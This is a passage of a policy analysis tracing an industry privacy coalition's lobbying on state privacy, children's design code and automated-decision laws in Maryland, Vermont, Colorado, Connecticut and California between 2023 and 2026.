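Maryland was the coalition's clearest defeat. In 2023 it had offered not to oppose a bill that matched Connecticut's law. Kingman (2024), in *Comprehensive Privacy (SB 541)*, opposed the 2024 bill as drafted but hoped legislators could amend and pass it. He listed no specific amendments and referred to concerns he had already raised with the sponsors. He asked in general terms for legislators to remove provisions found in no other state's law and add those found in all the others.

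The legislature largely ignored this request in its rules on sensitive data. The Maryland law, which took effect in October 2025, lets a company process such data only if doing so is strictly necessary for a product or service that the person requested. The person's consent doesn't remove this requirement. The law also bans the sale of sensitive data, so a fitness app that could sell a user's health data with consent under Connecticut's law can't do so in Maryland.

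The coalition avoided the private right of action that was in the 2023 bill. Kingman's 2024 letter doesn't mention private lawsuits, so the sponsors may have dropped that provision before he wrote it. Love told Maine Morning Star that one industry group after another had asked for a few amendments, until she and her colleagues decided they had had enough. Having many groups make similar arguments may have backfired in Maryland.

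### Children's design codes

The United Kingdom's design code has been in force since September 2021. California passed its own version, but a federal court blocked it in September 2023, finding that parts of it probably violated the First Amendment. NetChoice, a coalition member, had brought the case.

The coalition explained its position in testimony on two Maryland bills, *Age Appropriate Design Code (SB 844)* (2023) and *Age Appropriate Design Code (SB 571)* (2024). The first bill failed, and the sponsors revised the code before trying again.

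| Issue | The coalition's objection | Maryland's 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A single threshold of 18 treats a 4-year-old like a 16-year-old | Kept the threshold |
| Services covered | "Likely to be accessed by children" takes in nearly every website | Changed to "reasonably likely" |
| Age checks | Companies will have to verify users' ages, and teenagers will lose their anonymity | Dropped the age estimation requirement and barred companies from collecting extra data to determine age |
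| Content | Websites will remove material that might upset a young child | Defined the harms and protected children's freedom to search for content |
| Who must comply | The rules single out businesses and leave out governments and nonprofits | Still applied to businesses |

Kingman gave the example of a newspaper covering the war in Ukraine. He argued that it might need a full site for adults and a sanitized one for minors, and would have to learn every reader's age to direct them to the right one. In 2024 he called the new language on age verification "meaningless", because a company can't apply separate rules to minors without knowing who they are. A company could avoid checking ages by giving everyone the settings meant for minors, but it could lose advertising revenue from adults, so many would still want to sort their users by age.

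The House sponsor answered these objections in the Maryland General Assembly's *HB 603 Testimony* (2024). The sponsor said the bill included the word "reasonably" because opponents had argued that it would apply to every website and app. The coalition had made that argument in 2023, so it plausibly contributed to the change. The sponsor also credited other stakeholders and lessons from the California case, and the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2024) lists NetChoice, TechNet and several other groups opposing the 2024 bill.

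The sponsor also pointed out that no company had challenged the British code in court, and that TikTok and Google had praised it. This is a good reply to the complaint that companies can't comply, but it doesn't settle the constitutional question, since Britain has no First Amendment. Kingman's evidence had a similar weakness. He cited civil liberties and LGBTQ groups as fellow critics, but his sources were speakers at a New Mexico hearing and a joint letter about a federal bill.

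Neither of the coalition's statements discusses impact assessments, a central part of the code. A company must assess whether each service that children are reasonably likely to use serves their best interests, and plan how the service will do so. Fines can reach $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Maryland Kids Code Becomes Law*. For a violation affecting 10,000 children, fines could reach $25 million if it was negligent and $75 million if it was intentional.

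The state attorney general's office found the bill "not clearly unconstitutional" in *House Bill 603 and Senate Bill 571* (2024), and the law took effect on October 1, 2024. By February 2025 it faced a constitutional challenge, according to Sanchez's *Testimony from Future of Privacy Forum* (2025).

Vermont passed a code in 2025, this time as a separate bill. Scott signed it a year after vetoing the earlier version. It protects users under 18 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) lists sections on a minimum duty of care, default privacy settings and prohibited design practices, but none on impact assessments. The attorney general can make rules on how companies check ages, including methods that protect privacy.

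The coalition isn't on the witness list for the Vermont code, so its view of the final text is unclear, though the law has the same single age threshold of 18 that Kingman had criticized in Maryland. NetChoice testified, as did a lawyer for Dish Network and DIRECTV, and DIRECTV is another coalition member.

### Maryland and Vermont in 2026

By 2026 the coalition was treating Maryland's strict privacy law as settled and arguing over amendments to it. The main proposal would have barred companies from handing over personal data in response to subpoenas and other legal demands that relate only to immigration enforcement. In *SB504* (2026) and nearly identical House testimony, *HB 711* (2026), the coalition asked for a six-month delay and for the ban to apply only when a company knows the purpose of the demand.

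The coalition argued that this would not narrow the ban, since subpoenas often don't state their purpose and a company shouldn't have to guess. But the coalition's wording did not require the company to ask. If an immigration agency sent a subpoena that gave no reason, a company could hand over someone's address without breaking the law.

The coalition also opposed classifying data as sensitive based on how a company uses it. If a retailer analyzed shopping records to find out which customers were immigrants, the bill would have made the records themselves sensitive. The coalition's alternative, borrowed from Colorado's rules, would have protected only the conclusions the retailer drew from them.

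Vermont legislators returned to privacy with a new bill, S.71, which the Senate passed 29 to 0 in March 2026. The House committee then worked on a stricter version. On May 12 the coalition sent the committee a chart comparing the May 8 draft with Connecticut's law, with points numbered up to 49. Representative Monique Priestley, a main author of H.121, replied three days later. *Response to National Industry Lobbyist Comparison Document* (Priestley, 2026) also lists members named on the coalition's website, among them AT&T, Capital One, Humana, Verizon and Walgreens.

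Priestley accused the coalition of holding Vermont to Connecticut's original 2022 law and largely ignoring later changes. The accusation is only partly fair. The chart cites Connecticut's 2025 amendments and includes some of their terms, but it leaves out the changes that Connecticut legislators passed in May 2026, including a ban on selling precise location data. Priestley had a stronger case against the chart's claims about other states. The coalition wrote that every other state allows companies to process sensitive data with consent, but Maryland does not.

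The final law came out much closer to what the coalition wanted.

| Issue | Draft of May 8 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Allowed against companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue | Not allowed; only the attorney general can enforce the law |
| Processing sensitive data | Only if strictly necessary for a requested service | Allowed with consent, if reasonably necessary for the purpose of collection |
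| Selling sensitive data | Banned | Allowed with consent |
| Agents acting for consumers | Could use all of a person's rights | Can opt out for them |
| Nonprofits | Only certain kinds exempt | Only certain kinds exempt |

The coalition had objected to the draft on all five points, and it got its way on the first four. Priestley's reply is some of the best evidence of the coalition's influence because it comes from an opponent. She wrote that the May 8 draft had already adopted California's data minimization standard in response to concerns from the coalition and the Chamber, and that industry lobbyists had taken part in working sessions with the committee's leaders before an earlier draft.

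The chart's own effect is less certain. On May 20, eight days after the coalition sent it, Sullivan and Diamond told the committee in *Vermont Chamber of Commerce Analysis of S.71 Draft 4.2* (2026) that a new draft was much closer to the laws of nearby states. But the Chamber had also been pressing for that change, and in *Data Privacy Bill Advances with Significant Changes Following Intense Debate* (2026) it called itself a "chief advocate" for businesses. Legislators also knew that Scott had vetoed a bill that allowed private lawsuits and had asked for something like Connecticut's law.

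The House passed the final version 129 to 3, according to VermontBiz's *Legislature passes data privacy bill, S.71* (2026), and Scott signed it on June 16. EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote no, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* nevertheless ranks the law among the broadest in the country. It applies to companies that handle the data of 35,000 residents, or the sensitive data of 3,000, and it lets people question some automated decisions about them. Much of this comes from Connecticut's amendments to its own law, so copying Connecticut meant accepting broader rules in 2026 than in 2022.

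The law takes effect on January 1, 2028, and companies' right to cure violations expires in mid-2029. The legislature added a warning that it will consider letting people sue if the attorney general doesn't get enough money to enforce the law.

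## AI and automated decisions: Colorado, Connecticut and California, 2023 to 2026

The coalition has mostly advised states to wait to regulate AI. In October 2025 William Chanes Martinez, the second lawyer who represents it, told a New Mexico legislative committee to pass a comprehensive privacy law first, not to copy the European Union's AI Act, and to study the technology before regulating it. By then Colorado had passed a broad AI law and postponed it, and Connecticut had twice failed to pass one. California's privacy agency had narrowed its draft rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software that processes personal data to make or guide decisions about people.

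### What the coalition asks for

Chanes Martinez wanted states to start with privacy because every AI system depends on data. If an algorithm decided who got an insurance discount, he said, a privacy law would let customers find out how it had used their data and correct any mistakes. He denied that companies can get around these laws with a broadly worded privacy policy. A company that collects data to verify accounts, for example, can't train an unrelated AI model on it without permission.

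The two enforcement cases he cited don't support this very well. One was a federal case against a company for false claims about its facial recognition software. The other, a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline, enforced California's privacy law, which is not the model he was recommending.

The laws he did recommend do not cover many of the decisions that AI bills target. The Virginia model exempts banks. Colorado's privacy law protects people in their personal and household lives but not as employees or job applicants, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). A state with only this kind of law would do little for someone denied a job or a bank loan by software.

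Chanes Martinez warned against European rules, noting that business investment grew by 6.8% in the euro area between late 2021 and late 2024, compared with 15.4% in the United States. But the EU's AI Act only came into force in August 2024, so these figures can't measure its effect.

He was more accommodating about who should be responsible for an AI system. Several state bills divide duties between the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. He said this division reflected "a growing consensus". He also praised the risk assessments that privacy laws already require for profiling and sensitive data. He didn't discuss trade secrets or private lawsuits.

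The coalition's most important request on AI is that a system count as "high risk" only if no human reviews its decisions. Chanes Martinez made this request to Connecticut legislators in February 2025, according to the General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), which summarizes the testimony on that year's AI bill. If hiring software recommended rejecting 480 of 500 applicants and a recruiter approved the list, the software would probably fall outside the law under this test.

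More lenient treatment of such software may be justified, since a careful reviewer can catch its mistakes. AdvaMed, a trade group for medical device makers, asked Connecticut for a similar exemption, arguing that AI acting alone carries a different level of risk from AI that assists a person.

Thirteen labor and consumer groups, including the ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports, argued in a presentation to Colorado policymakers, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, that the exemption would leave the law with little effect. They cited a study which found that employers had almost totally ignored New York City's law on hiring software, which applies only when the software effectively replaces or dominates human judgment. An employer can decide for itself that the software was one factor among many, and then it doesn't have to tell applicants about it. Applicants who don't know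 about the software can't challenge that decision.

Colorado's privacy rules take a middle course, covering some human-reviewed decisions but not others. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that companies must honor opt-outs from profiling when a decision is solely automated or when a human merely reviews it. Companies may refuse an opt-out when a human is more closely involved, as long as they give the person certain information about the decision.

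### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. Consequential decisions significantly affect matters such as a person's job, loan, housing, insurance, health care or education. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could change the outcome, so the law would have covered the hiring software above even if a recruiter approved the list.

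The company that sold the software would have been the developer, and the employer would have been the deployer. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination by the system. The developer had to give the employer documents on the system's training data, limits and bias testing. If the developer learned that the system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state attorney general.

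The employer had to run a risk management program, and to assess the system's impact every year and after any substantial modification. It also had to tell applicants about the system, explain the main reasons for a rejection and, in most cases, let them appeal to a human. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and companies had a right to cure violations.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations". On May 24, the coalition and 15 other groups sent him the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024). The signers included TechNet (a coalition member), the Colorado Hospital Association and several financial trade groups. They said legislators had rushed the bill through in under four weeks and left most of the groups' concerns unaddressed. They objected to the attorney general's broad power to make rules, and argued that existing laws on employment,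 discrimination and defamation already protected people whatever technology a company used. They asked for a task force to revise the law before it took effect.

The groups also complained about how Colorado had coordinated its bill with a similar one in Connecticut. The sponsors were trying to keep the two texts the same, so Colorado lobbyists had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what was coming a week or two later. The groups called this a "valiant attempt" to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but said it had confused everyone. Once Connecticut's bill failed, they warned that Colorado would be an outlier. The coalition signed the letter making these complaints, although it usually asks states for matching laws.

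Labor and consumer groups also cited existing discrimination law, but they used it to argue that the new law was too weak. They said discrimination is generally illegal no matter how much care a company took to prevent it, while SB 24-205 required only reasonable care. They wanted an outright ban on selling or using discriminatory systems, and they wanted individuals and local prosecutors to be able to sue.

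The letter to Polis proposed no new wording. In December 2024, three of the coalition's allies, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, proposed changes in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*. They wanted to limit the duty of care to known risks, have companies give the attorney general documents only when the office had reasonable cause to suspect a violation, and let companies withhold any "confidential or proprietary" information as well as trade secrets.

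That last request would have undone a compromise. According to the labor and consumer groups, the original bill had let companies withhold anything they considered confidential. Legislators then limited the exemption to trade secrets and required companies to tell people when they used it. The groups warned that if industry reopened the issue, they would try to remove the exemption. The coalition didn't sign the December proposals, so its only link to them is TechNet's membership.

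### Delay, a lawsuit and a replacement

Attempts to amend the law failed in the regular session of 2025. In a special session later that year, legislators only postponed it, from February 1 to June 30, 2026, which gave companies five more months before they had to comply. Chanes Martinez told New Mexico that Colorado's experience showed what happens when a state legislates before reaching agreement.

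xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026, claiming that parts of the law violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to intervene, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The attorney general agreed to hold off enforcement while the court considered xAI's request for an injunction. Meanwhile, a working group that Polis had set up produced proposals that led to a replacement, SB 26-189. It passed both chambers by large majorities, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said of the first that "it was pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

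The new law applies to ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants.

| Issue | 2024 law | 2026 law | What industry had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No duty of care; existing discrimination laws apply | Letter to Polis: existing laws are enough. TechNet and its partners: limit the duty to known risks |
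| Impact assessments | Every year and after major changes | None | TechNet and its partners: no more than one a year |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning of likely discrimination | None | TechNet and its partners: only on request |
| Rules by the attorney general | Broad power to make them | Must make some and may make others | Letter to Polis: the power is too broad |
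| Secrecy | Companies may withhold trade secrets | Companies needn't disclose trade secrets, source code or model weights | TechNet and its partners: add all confidential or proprietary information |
| Private lawsuits under the law | Not allowed | Not allowed | No request needed |

Companies got more on discrimination and impact assessments than TechNet and its partners had proposed in 2024, but less on the attorney general's rules, which the letter to Polis had specifically criticized. The law also doesn't adopt the test the coalition proposed in Connecticut, because software can materially influence a human's decision.

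The new law still gives people some rights. A deployer must tell them that it uses ADMT and, if the decision goes against them, explain the software's role within 30 days. They can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overrule the software and can't simply defer to it. A company has 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed. This right expires in 2030.

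EPIC objected that the law drops many of the safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the industries most likely to use automated decision-making technology (ADMT). For example, most health care organizations covered by federal privacy law are largely exempt, and insurers that follow Colorado's rules on algorithms generally count as compliant. Employers no longer have to check whether their software discriminates, though applicants may learn from a notice that software contributed to their rejection.

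The coalition seems to have had little influence on this result. Polis had already expressed doubts about the law before the letter arrived, and the groups began the letter by thanking him for doing so. The law then faced a lawsuit and opposition from the Trump administration. It is unclear whether the coalition or any of its member companies belonged to the working group.

SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must finish the required rules by then. The court order gave xAI until June 11, 2026, to ask for an injunction against the new law. EPIC thought the changes might have made some or all of xAI's claims moot.

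### Connecticut

Senator James Maroney, who had negotiated the 2022 privacy law with Kingman, spent three sessions on an AI bill. The Senate passed the first version on April 24, 2024, according to Plural Policy (2024). It resembled Colorado's bill but also covered generative AI, as the definitions in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Connecticut 2024 SB00002 Comm Sub* (2024) show. Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, and the bill died in the House. Lamont said "You shouldn't have one state doing it" in an interview that the coalition and its allies quoted to Polis two weeks later. It is unclear what the coalition itself did about the bill that year.

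Its position on the 2025 version is better documented. Besides the human review test, Chanes Martinez asked the committee to clarify the definitions of developer, deployer and consequential decision. He wanted to remove the category of "integrator", a company that builds someone else's AI system into its own product, and delete the term "general-purpose artificial intelligence model" so that the bill would cover only high-risk systems. He also proposed changing "discriminatory or harmful" content to "unlawful" content, which would be easier for companies to apply but would leave out harmful content that is legal.

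Many others opposed the bill or wanted changes. Hospitals and banks asked for exemptions. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that complying would cost about $224 million. Consumer Reports and the teachers' union AFT asked for a private right of action, and Consumer Reports also wanted companies to tell people about a system before it could make a decision against them. EPIC asked for an outright ban on algorithmic discrimination, as the labor and consumer groups had in Colorado.

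Two groups disagreed on whether the bill had become stronger since 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum called it "significantly more expansive", while the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information complained that it weakened consumer protection and transparency. Both may have been right, because the bill covered more technology but required fewer public disclosures.

In March the committee approved a revised text that it said clarified definitions. But the bill still placed duties on integrators, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), so the coalition had not won one of its simplest requests. The Senate passed the bill in May, but it stalled again. Lamont's economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, had told the committee that the bill's new discrimination rules were unnecessary and might drive companies out of the state. Because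 the governor's administration opposed those rules, the coalition's testimony was probably not decisive.

In 2026, Maroney succeeded with SB 5, a broader bill on online safety. It passed the Senate 32 to 4 and the House 131 to 17, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026), and Lamont signed it on May 27. It covers AI companions and sets up a state AI policy office, among other things. Its rules on automated decisions apply only to employment, which makes them much narrower than those in the earlier bills. Developers must give employers the information they need to comply, and Connecticut's existing ban on job discrimination now extends to automated hiring processes, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

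Limiting the rules to employment helped companies more than most of the edits the coalition had requested in 2025, because a lender or insurer that uses AI to refuse customers has no duties under this part of the law. The coalition did less well on general-purpose models. SB 5 requires their developers to mark synthetic content, including images, so that people can detect it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the employment rules, and companies have 60 days to cure a violation. The coalition normally asks for this kind of enforcement. But both terms were already in Maroney's 2024 bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*, so they don't show that lobbyists won a concession in 2026.

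The coalition's view of SB 5 is unknown, but other business lobbyists opposed it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had signed the letter to Polis, called the bill "unworkable" in its testimony (CCIA, 2026). Senator Tony Hwang, a Republican, told CT Mirror that SB 5 and a privacy bill passed two days later were a "double whammy" for Connecticut businesses.

### California's rules on automated decisions

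In California, the argument was over regulations that the state's privacy agency was writing under an existing state privacy law. An early draft covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. In *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, the Future of Privacy Forum asked the agency to clarify that phrase. The draft also required risk assessments and opt-outs for "extensive profiling", which included profiling people to target ads. The AAPC, a trade group for political consultants, asked the agency to remove advertising from that definition.

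On February 19, 2025, a large group of business associations called the draft an "existential threat" to the state's business environment and asked the agency to narrow it significantly (*CPPA Coalition Letter*, 2025). Eighteen state legislators sent their own critical letter the same day. The California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it, as its lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The two letters looked like separate objections from business and from elected officials, but the Chamber had written the legislators' letter and probably much of their argument.

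The agency published a weaker draft in May. EPIC objected that the new definition of ADMT left out tools that assist human decisions (*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, 2025). A group of organizations said they were "deeply disappointed" by the changes (EPIC, *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment*, 2025). Consumer Reports asked the agency to restore several protections (Gedye, Schwartz and Brookman, *Comments of Consumer Reports*, 2025). The Business Software Alliance welcomed many of the changes but wanted further changes (California Privacy Protection Agency, *CCPA Updates All Written Comments*, 2025).

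California's final rules took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must assess the risks, tell people beforehand and let them opt out, according to The Box Commons' *Preliminary Comment on CPPA Opt-Out Preference Signals*. The opt-out no longer covers profiling for ads.

The change in the definition of ADMT resembles the coalition's request to Connecticut legislators three months earlier to exclude decisions that a human reviews. But it is unclear whether the coalition signed the business groups' letter or sent the agency its own comments. California's rules are better evidence of what the wider business lobby could achieve, and the Chamber was the most visible participant in that effort.
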